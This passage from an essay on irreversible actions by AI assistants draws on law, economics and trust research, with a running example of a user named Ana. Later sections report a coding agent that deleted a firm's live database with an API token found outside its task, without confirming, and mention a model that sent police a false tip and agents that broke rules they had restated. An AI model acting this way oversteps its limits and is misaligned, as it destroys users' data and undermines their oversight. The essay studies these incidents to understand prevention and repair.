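Zhai and colleagues give a formula for the idempotent class, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), meaning that taking the action twice has the same effect as taking it once. Reading a file fits the formula, but so does deleting a folder, because there is nothing left to delete the second time. Sorting tools by the formula alone would therefore put deletion among the actions that never need undoing. The verbal condition, that the action leaves the world unchanged, is more reliable because it excludes deletion.

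In their scheme, Zhai and colleagues pair creating a file with deleting it as an example of a reversible action, but list deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. Both classifications are correct, so a fixed label on the "delete" tool will sometimes be wrong.

For a whole task *T*, they define a reversibility ratio:

ρ(*T*) = (idempotent and reversible tools available for *T*) ÷ (all tools available for *T*)

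Suppose Ana's assistant can list, read, move and rename folders, and can also delete them permanently and send emails. Four of the six tools are idempotent or reversible, so ρ, the share of such tools, is about 0.67. It stays at 0.67 whether the assistant sends no emails or 140, because ρ depends on which tools are available, not on how they are used. Zhai and colleagues claim that a run of *n* steps will on average include at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are hard or impossible to undo. That follows only if the agent uses the tools for those actions at least in proportion to their share of the toolbox. In their event-planning task, eight of the 15 planned steps are searches or drafts, which leaves at most seven that are hard to undo. Yet at a ρ of 0.25, the lowest they tested, the formula implies at least 11.

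They also ran an experiment with simulated tools. Partway through a task, the user contradicted something the agent had already done, such as by replacing an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue. The agent went back to its earliest conflicting action, undid or compensated for what it had done since, and continued under the new instructions. A separate copy of the model that ran the agent scored the outcomes from 1 to 5. When the agent could exactly undo everything, it scored 3.70, close to the 3.89 of an agent that had known about the change from the start. At lower ratios, it fell 0.44 to 0.77 points behind. This supports the paper's main claim, that an agent's past effects on the world limit how well it can adapt. But among the lower ratios, the gap was smallest at the lowest one, so the ratio is a poor guide to how far behind an agent will fall.

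### When going back is the wrong goal

An exact inverse restores the state before the action, which is what Ana wants if she spots a mistake at once. If she spots it later, an exact inverse may do new damage. Suppose the assistant changes a figure in her price list on Monday, and on Tuesday her colleague Ben adds twenty products to the same file. On Wednesday Ana notices the wrong figure and asks for the earlier version. The assistant restores that version exactly, which deletes Ben's products.

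Ana wanted the list as it would now be if the assistant had never touched it, with the old figure and Ben's products. Climate researchers have a similar choice of standard. Among the definitions of reversibility that Buhr and colleagues collected, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe it as the climate's ability to return to its initial state. Schwinger and colleagues (2022) instead compare two simulated worlds, one that emits too much carbon dioxide and later removes the excess, and one that never emits it. An aspect of the climate is reversible if it ends up the same in both, allowing for natural variation. This comparison suits Ana better because it keeps changes that would have happened anyway.

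However, nobody can observe what would have happened if the assistant had left the price list alone, and the answer may be unclear. If Ben set some of his prices by comparison with the wrong figure, correcting that figure leaves those products mispriced, and even he may not know what he would otherwise have charged. The two standards give the same answer for a folder that nobody has touched since, but their answers diverge as other people build on the result. This is one reason an action becomes harder to reverse the longer it goes unnoticed. "The earlier state" in the definition should therefore cover only what the action changed, including its effects on later work, and leave everyone else's contributions in place.

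### Every action changes something for good

Deciding which respects matter is the hardest part of the definition. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A couple who divorce will still have been married. Whether an act is irreversible depends on how we describe it, and every act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough. Even when Ana's assistant only reads a file, it uses a second and some electricity that nobody can recover.

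Zhai and colleagues deal with this by leaving time and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) out of the state. They call these sunk costs and argue that they are irrelevant to how far to roll back. That is reasonable once the assistant has spent them, but an assistant deciding whether to start a job that will use £500 worth of computing can't ignore that cost.

Whoever writes the list of facts for the planning definition must make a similar decision about what to include, since the mathematics works equally well with different lists. If the list includes the time of day, no action is reversible, because no action can restore an earlier time. If it leaves out what clients know, sending an email becomes reversible, because the assistant can restore every fact on the list by deleting the message from the "Sent" folder.

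In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also partly evaluates. In thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, irreversibility is a neutral property, and no real process is completely reversible. That sense can't help sort Ana's requests, because all of them would be irreversible. Doctors ordinarily call an injury irreversible when neither healing nor treatment will restore the lost function, and an economist might call an investment irreversible when the investor can't recover the money. Both uses pick out a few changes according to what people care about, such as walking or money.

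Environmental scientists use the word in this loaded way too. Buhr and colleagues call irreversibility a "thick" concept in environmental science, which is philosophers' term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. They examined 91 scientific articles that relied on the idea of irreversibility or reversibility, and 74.7% never defined it. Specialists in one field may share enough assumptions to manage without a definition, but Ana and her assistant may not.

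Not every lasting change is worth worrying about. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions. Permanence is a reason for care only when the change is for the worse and large enough to matter, and both of these are value judgments.

### How much the assistant has to know about Ana

This complicates any plan to protect Ana by having her assistant take special care over irreversible actions. The plan is meant for cases where the assistant misreads what she wants. But if the assistant must know what she values to recognise an irreversible action, the same misreading could keep it from recognising one.

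The hopeful reply is that the assistant needs only a coarse part of that knowledge. It has to know that the owner of a firm might want client records back, but not whether Ana herself wants to keep the folders of clients who may return. A list of such things would be fairly short and much the same for everyone, covering health, money, access to accounts, legal commitments, sole copies of documents and what other people know. An assistant trained on human writing has read about all of these many times. It can also include doubtful items, because a needless entry only means an extra question for Ana or some storage for backups. Pols and Romijn's test fits this reply because they ask what a party "has reason to consider" irreplaceable, which an outsider can often judge without knowing the party well.

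But whether something is replaceable can depend on why its owner values it. Pols and Romijn note that if people value a thing as a means to an end, anything that serves that end can replace it, but if they value the thing itself, nothing can. A rebuilt Eiffel Tower might attract as many tourists and still not be the Eiffel Tower. Suppose that, to save space, Ana's assistant replaces her scanned letters with searchable text and discards the scans. Every word survives, so the assistant thinks it has done nothing irreversible. But one letter was from her late father, and she had kept it for his handwriting. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, observes that even when people can partly restore what was lost, it may not be enough, and outsiders may never know whether it is. The assistant is an outsider here, and it could not have learned to keep the scans from a general list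 of valuable things.

Erring on the safe side also has limits when a list is this broad. Every email changes what somebody knows, so if the assistant sends 200 a week, the list flags all of them, even if Ana would regret only two. Using general knowledge of business to exclude receipts and meeting confirmations might cut that to 20. But the notice about new terms looked routine, and a rule broad enough to flag it would also flag most of the firm's correspondence.

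Coarse knowledge is probably enough for losses that nearly everyone would mind and that everyday work seldom threatens, such as losing the only copy of a contract or access to an account. Those risks are rare enough that an assistant can pause every time one arises. But when the same kind of change happens all day and only Ana's circumstances make one instance serious, or when she values something for a private reason, the assistant needs much the same knowledge it lacked when it misread her. Without that knowledge, it can catch the serious case only by also stopping her for many harmless ones.

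## Undoing a mistake and making up for it

When nobody can reverse an action, someone may still be able to make up for it. Suppose Ana's assistant makes three mistakes. It books her a train ticket for the wrong day, but the train company refunds the whole £80. It sends an old laptop that she still used for her accounts to a recycler, who shreds it. It also sends a shredding firm a box of papers containing the only print of a photograph of her parents' wedding.

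The refund restores what Ana lost, since one £80 is as good as another. Nobody can restore the laptop, but a new one can replace it. In *The Irreplaceability of Place*, Madock (2021) writes that he wouldn't regret losing and replacing his computer, as long as he had a copy of his work, because he values the computer as a tool. The photograph is different because Ana can't buy another. The company that makes the assistant could pay her £1,000 for it, but she could only spend the money on other things.

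Restoration is the same as reversal. Replacement and payment are forms of compensation, which means giving someone something to make up for a loss without undoing it. (Software engineers use "compensation" more loosely, for any step that offsets an earlier one, so they might count the refund too.) Harm is irreparable if nobody can reverse it or adequately compensate for it.

Whether a mistake can be undone or made up for depends on the circumstances. If Ana needed the train to get to her sister's birthday and every seat that day is now sold, the refund returns her £80, but she still misses the birthday. If the laptop held the only copy of her accounts, a new one replaces the hardware but not the accounts. It also matters who pays. If the assistant orders the new laptop on Ana's card, she has a laptop again but is £900 poorer, so nobody has compensated her.

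### Other means to the same ends

The philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes replacement from payment in "Theories of Compensation" (1989), reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. He defines compensation as giving people the exact equivalent of what they lost, which can be done in two ways. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the ends they already had, as an artificial limb does for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation satisfies other ends instead, enough to leave them as well off overall. Goodin's example is an all-expenses-paid Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved.

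A new laptop replaces the means because it lets Ana keep doing her accounts. The £1,000 might buy her a holiday she enjoys as much as she enjoyed having the photograph, but she would still have no picture of her parents' wedding. In Goodin's terms, she would be as well off as before but differently off.

Standard welfare economics ignores this difference. Economists draw indifference curves, each of which joins the combinations of goods that a person likes equally, and they treat people as fully compensated once they are back on the curve they started from. If Ana would have swapped the photograph for £5,000, then £5,000 puts her back on her curve. Goodin argues that this may not be enough, because pushing people out of their existing projects and into others makes their lives less coherent and overrides their choice of what to pursue. If someone sold his house without asking him, he would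 have a complaint even if the price was one he would have accepted, because he never agreed to the sale.

The argument from choice is the stronger of the two. Some people don't mind an incoherent life, as Goodin admits, but even they would want to make the changes themselves.

He also finds that existing policies mostly try to replace means. Governments provide wheelchair ramps and talking books, but no monogamous society lets a blind man marry two wives to make up for his blindness. An Oxford survey in the late 1970s covered 18 kinds of financial support for ill or injured people in the United Kingdom, and only four or five paid anything for pain and suffering or lost faculties. Most of the support replaced lost income or covered extra expenses. This is weak evidence for his moral claim, since governments may find lost wages easier to measure than grief.

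The distinction also depends on how we describe someone's ends. If Ana wanted to be happy, a holiday is another means to that end. If she wanted to see her parents' faces, a cousin's print of the same picture would do. If she wanted to keep that particular print, nothing could replace it, as with her father's letter. Only Ana can say which of these she wanted, and she may have wanted all of them.

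Goodin thinks Ana should get ends-displacing compensation if nothing better is available, but he argues that the prospect of paying it can't justify causing the loss. He contrasts paying a soldier's widow £100,000 after snipers have killed her husband with using that figure beforehand to decide whether to buy flak jackets. Similarly, a company's willingness to pay for lost photographs is no reason to let its assistant throw boxes away unchecked. Madock is more pessimistic. In *The Irreplaceability of Place*, he writes about island peoples who may lose their homelands, and argues that neither kind of compensation is adequate for an irreplaceable good. He adds that offering satisfaction of other ends can sometimes add to the harm; Ana, for example, might well feel insulted by a cheque for her parents' wedding photographs.

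### Paying without asking

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats a person's rights as a boundary around them and asks why we should ever forbid others to cross it, rather than let them cross if they compensate the victim. He also asks why only some crossings should require consent beforehand. Goodin lists Nozick among the writers who answer that nobody could fully compensate certain losses. Goodin himself accepts that money might leave someone as well off as before, even after an irreplaceable loss, but says it is the wrong kind of compensation to make the crossing permissible.

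Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, had already described the two options as ways for a legal system to protect an interest. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something of yours has to buy it at a price you agree to. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it if they pay an amount that someone else, such as a court, decides. A third rule, inalienability, forbids the sale even if both sides want it.

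An assistant that asks Ana before throwing out a photograph treats the photograph as protected by a property rule, whereas an assistant that throws it out without asking and leaves its own maker to compensate her relies on a liability rule.

Calabresi and Melamed show why societies need liability rules, even though these can look like a licence to take things. In their example, 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total, so a sale could benefit everyone. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the sale fails and the park isn't built. If the town can take the land and pay the owners for it, the park is built.

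Even if the valuation is accurate, owners paid $8,000 each get none of the $2 million gain, some of which they could have won by bargaining. The valuation may also be wrong. An owner who loves his land might say it is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. Officials can't tell whether he is sentimental or bluffing, so in practice they pay what the land is worth "objectively".

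Accidents provide another reason for liability rules, because drivers can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit. Neither reason applies fully to an assistant, since Ana is one person and the assistant can usually message her. But asking her about everything would take too much of her time. A liability rule may therefore be good enough for train tickets and laptops, where a refund or replacement makes up for the mistake, while a property rule makes more sense for family photographs. The difficulty, as with irreversible actions in general, is that the assistant has to recognise the photograph as an exception.

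### When courts decide that money is not enough

Courts have had to decide both what a wrongdoer owes after a loss and when to prevent the loss instead. The best-known standard for what a wrongdoer owes comes from a dispute over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia. Poland had taken possession of the factory, and in 1927 Germany applied to the Permanent Court of International Justice for reparation on behalf of two German companies. The court's 1928 judgment, in a passage that the legal database Trans-Lex reprints, says that reparation must "as far as possible, wipe-out all the consequences of the illegal ..." and re-establish the situation that would probably have existed without it. The same standard applies to Ana's price list.

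The standard also puts the remedies in order. Mendelson (1985) explains in *Compensation for Expropriation* that a state that has taken property unlawfully must first give it back. If it can't, it must pay what the returned property would be worth, plus damages for any loss not covered by that payment. The court refused to let Poland pay only what a lawful taking would have cost, because lawful and unlawful takings would then have had the same financial result. These remedies make good sense for a factory, whose owners mainly want what it can earn, but even when applied "as far as possible", they may make up for little of the loss of the photograph.

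A court can also try to prevent the loss with an injunction, an order to do or not do something. In English and American law, judges traditionally grant one only if the harm would otherwise be irreparable, meaning that money would not adequately remedy it. Courts apply a similar test when deciding whether to order someone to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Goodin cites a legal treatise that lists reasons for such an order, including sentimental associations and the difficulty of obtaining a duplicate. These reasons also distinguish the photograph from the laptop.

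In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the US Supreme Court (2008) ruled that a party asking a court to restrict an action before the case is over must show that irreparable harm is likely. Environmental groups had argued that the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises injured whales and other marine mammals. Lower courts restricted the sonar, holding that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough where the groups had a strong case. The Supreme Court called this too lenient. It also found that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the groups' interests, and it lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged. Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* lists the full test, under which the party must also show that it will probably win the case, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest.

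So even likely irreparable harm isn't always enough to justify an injunction, because stopping an activity can also do harm. But an assistant shouldn't wait until harm is likely before asking a question. An injunction restrains someone against their will, sometimes for years, whereas a question about a box of papers might take Ana half a minute to answer. A 5% chance of destroying the photograph wouldn't meet the *Winter* test, but it would still be an excellent reason to ask.

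Legal scholars disagree about how much the irreparable harm requirement matters. Laycock (1990), in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, argued that it rarely decides cases. On his account, judges recite the rule but readily find that money would be inadequate, and when they refuse an injunction they usually have another reason. *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (2015) counts eleven cases over about fifteen years in which the Supreme Court firmly entrenched the requirement that damages be an inadequate remedy. Both may be right, since Laycock was writing about courts in general up to 1990 and the later article is about one court since around 2000. If Laycock is right about ordinary cases, judges are already reluctant to make people accept money in place of the thing itself.

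An order to wait protects someone only if other people obey it in time. Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death after a 1982 bank robbery. *International Court of Justice Rules in Favor of Germany* reports that Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and Walter on 3 March. According to the American Society of International Law, Germany went to the International Court of Justice the day before Walter's execution. The next day, the court told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive while the court considered the case, but Arizona executed him later that day.

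The court announced its judgment in 2001 in *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations*. It held, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had broken a treaty by not promptly telling the brothers about their right to consular help. It also held, for the first time, that its orders to protect people's rights during a case are legally binding. Every government could learn from the judgment what such an order requires, but it came too late for Walter LaGrand, whom only the earlier order could have saved.

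### What the loss was worth to Ana

The company that makes the assistant needs to know very little about Ana to compensate her for the laptop, because the price of a similar machine is public. To compensate her properly for the photograph, the company would have to know how much it mattered to her, which is what the assistant got wrong when it sent the box away.

Suppose clearing out a storage unit will save Ana £200. The assistant thinks there is a 2% chance that she would mind losing something in it, and that she would value that item at about £100. The expected cost is 0.02 × £100 = £2, so the assistant clears the unit. If she would really value the item at £20,000, the expected cost is £400, and the assistant should have left the unit alone. A promise to compensate her doesn't help the assistant choose better, because the same mistaken belief leads it to expect to owe her only £100 if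 she minded.

Ana can partly put this right by saying what the photograph was worth, but she may have no figure in mind because she never thought of selling it. When a commission planning a third London airport asked residents how much money would compensate them for moving, 8% said that they would not move at any price. Goodin doubts their reason was that even £5 million for a £5,000 house would leave them worse off. He thinks they meant that money can't replace friends and neighbours.

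If Ana does name a figure, nobody can check it. Calabresi and Melamed note that someone who has lost an arm in an accident can always plausibly say they wouldn't have sold it for the sum offered. Whoever pays Ana can accept her figure, which gives people a reason to exaggerate, or use an outsider's estimate, which may repeat the assistant's mistake. Both options work only if she notices that the photograph is missing.

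### Money accepted in advance

People weigh nearly every risk against some benefit, including risks to things they could never replace. Workers accept dangerous jobs for higher pay. Ana lets her assistant handle her papers because it saves her several hours a week, even though she knows it sometimes makes mistakes. If she accepts that risk beforehand, it may seem odd to call a resulting loss irreparable.

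However, we can't reliably work out what would compensate someone for a loss by scaling up what they would accept for a small risk of it. Suppose Ana would accept £5 to run a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing a photograph. Multiplying by 1,000 gives £5,000, yet she might refuse £5,000 for the photograph itself. She isn't contradicting herself, because she would almost certainly keep the photograph if she took the £5, but would have to give it up to get the £5,000.

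People who would pay a great deal to prevent a loss may pay very little to insure against it. Goodin borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. A woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. Dividing $5,000 by the 5-point reduction suggests that she values a healthy breast at $100,000. But she may sensibly insure only her medical expenses, because a larger payout wouldn't give her the breast back. A vicar reasoned the same way after thieves took a Constable painting worth £100,000 that his church had insured for only £2,000. The church had never meant to sell the painting and could never replace it, so he saw no point in insuring it for its full value.

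Ana also has more options before the risk than after the loss. Beforehand she can refuse, ask for more compensation, or tell the assistant to leave the boxes in the attic alone. A property rule would give her this veto. Afterwards the photograph is gone, and she can only accept or reject what someone offers her.

The objection does show that advance consent can make an irreparable loss tolerable. If Ana understood that the assistant might shred something precious and decided that the hours it saved were worth the risk, she has less to complain about when it happens. But then it is her consent, not correction or payment, that makes the error tolerable. Her consent also covers only risks she had some idea of. She may not have thought of a wedding photograph when she told the assistant to clear out old papers, just as she didn't think of dormant clients when she mentioned old folders. To treat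 her general permission as consent to this particular risk, the assistant would again have to guess what she would mind.

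## Deaths, destroyed assets, leaked information and lost trust

After an irreversible mistake, a principal may still be able to keep the damage from spreading, repair part of it, or teach the assistant to avoid the next one. Their options depend largely on what they have lost.

### Deaths

A patient who dies because an assistant misread her instructions can no longer correct it. The company that made the assistant can apologise to her family, pay them and fix the software. That may make up for part of the family's loss, but nobody can compensate the patient.

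Courts that pass death sentences face the same limit. In the United States, appeal courts review every death sentence for mistakes, usually more than once, and nearly all defendants have a lawyer for as long as they are on death row. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues used the results of this scrutiny to estimate how often courts sentence innocent people to death (*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, 2014).

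Nobody can count such errors directly, since a court that knew a defendant was innocent would not have convicted him. The researchers therefore counted exonerations, which are official decisions that a convicted person is no longer legally guilty of the crime. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004. Of these, 117 (1.6%) were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That share understates the errors, because many prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two. Courts had also resentenced 2,675 others to prison, usually for life, after which people mostly stopped looking for mistakes in their cases. Prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those who did.

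Gross and colleagues estimated what share of people sentenced to death would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed on death row. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. It calculates the exoneration rate at each point in time among only the people still facing execution, then combines these rates. Suppose 100 people start on death row. In the first decade, courts exonerate two and move 48 to life sentences. In the second, they exonerate one of the remaining 50. A simple count gives 3%, but the method gives 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or about 4%, because it assumes that courts would have exonerated the 48 at the same rate as the 50 who stayed. For the real prisoners, the estimate was 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

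That assumption is probably wrong in two ways. Courts take most care just before an execution, so the people they execute are probably less likely to be innocent than those who remain on death row. But judges who doubt a prisoner's guilt often reduce the sentence, so prisoners with reduced sentences are probably more likely to be innocent. Nearly three times as many prisoners left death row for prison terms as for execution, so the second bias should outweigh the first. The estimate would still be 4.1% if none of the executed prisoners could have been exonerated and those with reduced sentences had 1.77 times the average chance of exoneration. The researchers consider 4.1% conservative for this reason, and because some innocent people never prove their innocence.

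If the figure held for the 1,320 people the United States executed between 1977 and the time of the study, about 54 of them would have been innocent. The researchers think the true number is lower, though they call it "all but certain" that several were innocent. At the time, nobody had been exonerated after being executed. That is weak evidence that they were all guilty, because most of the effort to prove a prisoner's innocence ends once the prisoner is dead.

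Correction also takes time. Prisoners executed by 2004 had spent an average of 10.7 years on death row. Exonerations since 1973 came an average of 10.1 years after conviction, and one took 33 years, so some evidence will arrive too late even in a system that waits a decade. An inquiry after an execution could still clear the prisoner's name, help the family and teach courts to avoid the same error, but only if somebody is still looking. The drop to one eighth is troubling because those prisoners were still alive and courts could have freed them. Whether people find a mistake depends on how hard they look, and they may look less hard once the prisoner no longer faces execution.

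### Destroyed assets

It can be hard to tell whether a destroyed asset is gone for good. PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, which hosts software and databases. The data was deleted on Friday 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

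According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it came across login credentials that didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (roughly, a virtual disk). To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give commands to another, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete data.

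The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete a volume that held the live database. Railway's system deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds, without a confirmation prompt. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and should have asked him first. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may not describe what caused that behaviour, but this one fits the events. If it is right, the agent made two mistakes. It wrongly believed that the volume was confined to staging, and it made a value-inference error in assuming that Crane wouldn't mind it deleting a volume without being asked to. Either mistake alone would probably have done little harm. If the agent had known Crane would mind, it would have asked him first, and if it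 had been right about the volume, it would have deleted only test data.

The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it, so Crane turned to repairing the damage. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and restored the old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. When the main copy of something is gone, parts of it often survive in other people's records and can be pieced together with work.

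Reports differ on how much of the database was recovered. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* described a partial backup with significant gaps, and Techzine wrote that the last few months of data couldn't be fully recovered. But on 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) adds that this was "apparently in full". The first two reports don't mention this recovery, so they probably describe the situation before it. The clearest claim of a full recovery is Railway's own. Crane had been talking to lawyers and had little reason to help the company exaggerate, but he didn't say in his post that he had checked every record.

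Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's command had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable. So for three days the deletion was irreversible for Crane, though Railway could have undone it. Pols and Romijn meant this kind of difference when they said that irreversibility is relative to a party.

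Other customers got less encouraging answers. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, concerns a volume that a customer lost through the same command on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes data immediately and permanently. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database's contents without deleting its volume asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. To work out beforehand whether a deletion was permanent, a customer would have needed to know about backups that Railway's documentation gave little reason to expect.

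Even a complete recovery on Monday came too late for Saturday's bookings. If the rental firms had entered new bookings in the meantime, someone also had to merge them with the recovered data, as with Ben's additions to Ana's price list. The most lasting result was that Railway now delays deletions by this route for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions through its website. The delay protects other customers whether or not their agents have learned from what Crane's agent did.

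In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the new season of *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had vanished from the production company's server. TV4 has confirmed the loss, and there seems to have been no surviving backup. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, blamed an AI agent with access to the server. But The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's own investigation attributed the loss to human error, not AI.

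The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work are gone. The new version won't match the old one exactly, since nobody will remember every cut. Most viewers won't mind, but the production company has to pay for the work twice. If the footage had been lost too, the season could not have been remade, because nobody can film the same competition again.

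### Leaked information

After a leak, unlike after a deletion, Ana hopes that no copy survives. Suppose her assistant sends 60 clients a newsletter that links to the wrong spreadsheet, one listing each client's discount. Ana can take the spreadsheet down, but she can't remove copies from her clients' computers or make the clients forget what they have read, so she can't regain control over who knows her prices.

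The harm depends on who has read the spreadsheet. If nobody has opened the link, taking the file down fully undoes the mistake. If the only reader is a client who is about to retire, the leak may do no harm. But if a client who pays full price finds that a competitor gets 20% off, Ana may have to match the discount or lose the account. Sending the same spreadsheet to her accountant wouldn't be a leak.

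Readers can also pass the information on. If each of the 60 clients reads the spreadsheet and has an independent 5% chance of forwarding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Ana may never find out who forwarded it or to whom, so she may not know how much damage there is to repair. Asking all 60 clients to ignore the spreadsheet could make things worse, because it gives those who hadn't noticed it a reason to look.

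Still, stopping a leak can help after the first mistake, because the harm grows as more people read the file. If ten clients have opened the link when Ana notices, she can keep the file from the other fifty. Crane couldn't limit the damage this way, because a single command had already deleted everything.

People can make some leaked secrets useless. If a stranger copies an API token like the one Crane's agent found, its owner can cancel it. But once an employer has read a patient's medical diagnosis, the patient can't make that information useless. Other secrets become less important over time. The lowest price Ana would accept from a client matters a great deal during a negotiation and very little once they have signed.

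Ana can at least warn the people a leak exposes. If the spreadsheet had contained bank details, her clients could watch their accounts or change their cards. She would still have broken their confidence, but they might avoid theft. Warning them quickly may do more good than trying to get every copy back.

A message can also do harm because it is false. The Insider mentions an Anthropic report on unintended actions its model Claude took in other organisations' systems, including sending police a false tip about a murder. A false statement is in one respect easier to correct than a true secret, because explaining that it is false gives people a reason to stop believing it. Ana can't do this with her discounts, which are real. But a correction wouldn't undo what the police had already done. If they had questioned someone because of the tip, that person's neighbours might still wonder why.

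### Lost trust

Unlike a deleted database, trust can recover without anyone having kept a copy. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects them to behave well. Ana shows this trust when she gives the assistant access to her drive and doesn't watch what it does.

They tested how trust recovers in a game with 262 participants, almost all aged 19 to 22. In each round, a participant had $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. The partner was fictional, and the experimenters had arranged for it to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Participants learned what the partner had done, or would have done, even in rounds when they kept their money.

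Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a false promise that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some received a promise to return $9 from then on, some an apology, some both and some neither. The researchers fitted a curve to participants' choices. The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of message on its own, in percentage points, compared with participants who saw the same behaviour but received no messages.

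| Message | Passing in round 3 | Passing in round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promises before rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise before round 3 | +58 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology before round 3 | +6 | +2 | +2 |

Among participants who had received no false promises, trust recovered well once the partner began to behave fairly. A new promise sped up the recovery, but by the sixth round trust had recovered almost as much without one. The apology had no significant effect in either round. Participants who had received false promises remained much less willing to pass their money. A new promise also had little effect on them at first, 51 points less in round 3 than on the others.

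Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the game lasted only seven rounds and the long-run figures extend a fitted curve beyond them. The experiment compares selfish behaviour alone with the same behaviour after promises that turned out to be false. It doesn't compare deliberate lies with honest promises later broken, and the two would have looked much the same to participants.

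Ana is in a similar position if her assistant says it has backed up the archive and then deletes the archive, but no backup exists. The assistant may have believed what it said, in which case it wasn't deceiving her, but she still sees a false assurance followed by a loss. If people respond to software as these students responded to a supposed human partner, which the experiment didn't test, the false assurance could damage her trust more than the deletion alone would have. An assistant that doesn't know whether a backup exists therefore does better to say so.

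The game also made trust easier to recover than it often is in practice. Participants saw the partner's fair behaviour whether or not they took part. If Ana stops giving her assistant work, she sees nothing that could change her mind. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that some betrayals end a relationship altogether. They also suspect that betrayals do more damage in established relationships than between strangers, and that a second betrayal could hurt more than the first.

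Lost trust therefore makes it harder for Ana to correct the assistant later. If she stops delegating, the assistant makes no new mistakes but also gets no chance to learn. If she keeps delegating but stops believing its reports, she has to check its work herself. At two minutes each, checking 100 reports a week would take three hours and twenty minutes, perhaps as long as the assistant saves her. If she checks only some of them, she will miss errors she would have learned about from a report she trusted. She may also start correcting work that was right, which would teach the assistant something false about what she wants.

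However, an assistant that has destroyed an archive has given Ana a reason to trust it less, and she is better off staying suspicious until something has changed. A promise is poor evidence of change. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested sometimes repeated a user's rule in their plans and then broke it. Crane's agent, by its own account, had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Its written confession was thorough but did nothing to ensure that the next agent would behave differently.

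Restrictions on the assistant make it safer but can also make its good behaviour harder to interpret. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan (2002), in which binding contracts hindered trust because people credited good behaviour to the contract rather than to the person. If Ana's drive blocks every permanent deletion, a year without one shows that the drive works, but not what the assistant would do on a drive that allowed them. Often she may not need to know, because she can rely on the drive instead.

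Restoring what was lost may do more to regain trust than anything the assistant could say. While his data was missing, Crane wrote that he was appalled by Railway's response and urged other customers to reconsider using the company. After he heard the data was back, he wrote that he had always loved its service and wanted to help improve its tools. This is only one case, and we can't know how he would have felt if the data had stayed lost. But after an irreversible mistake, whoever made it has to regain trust without being able to restore what they destroyed.

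### Forgiving what nobody can undo

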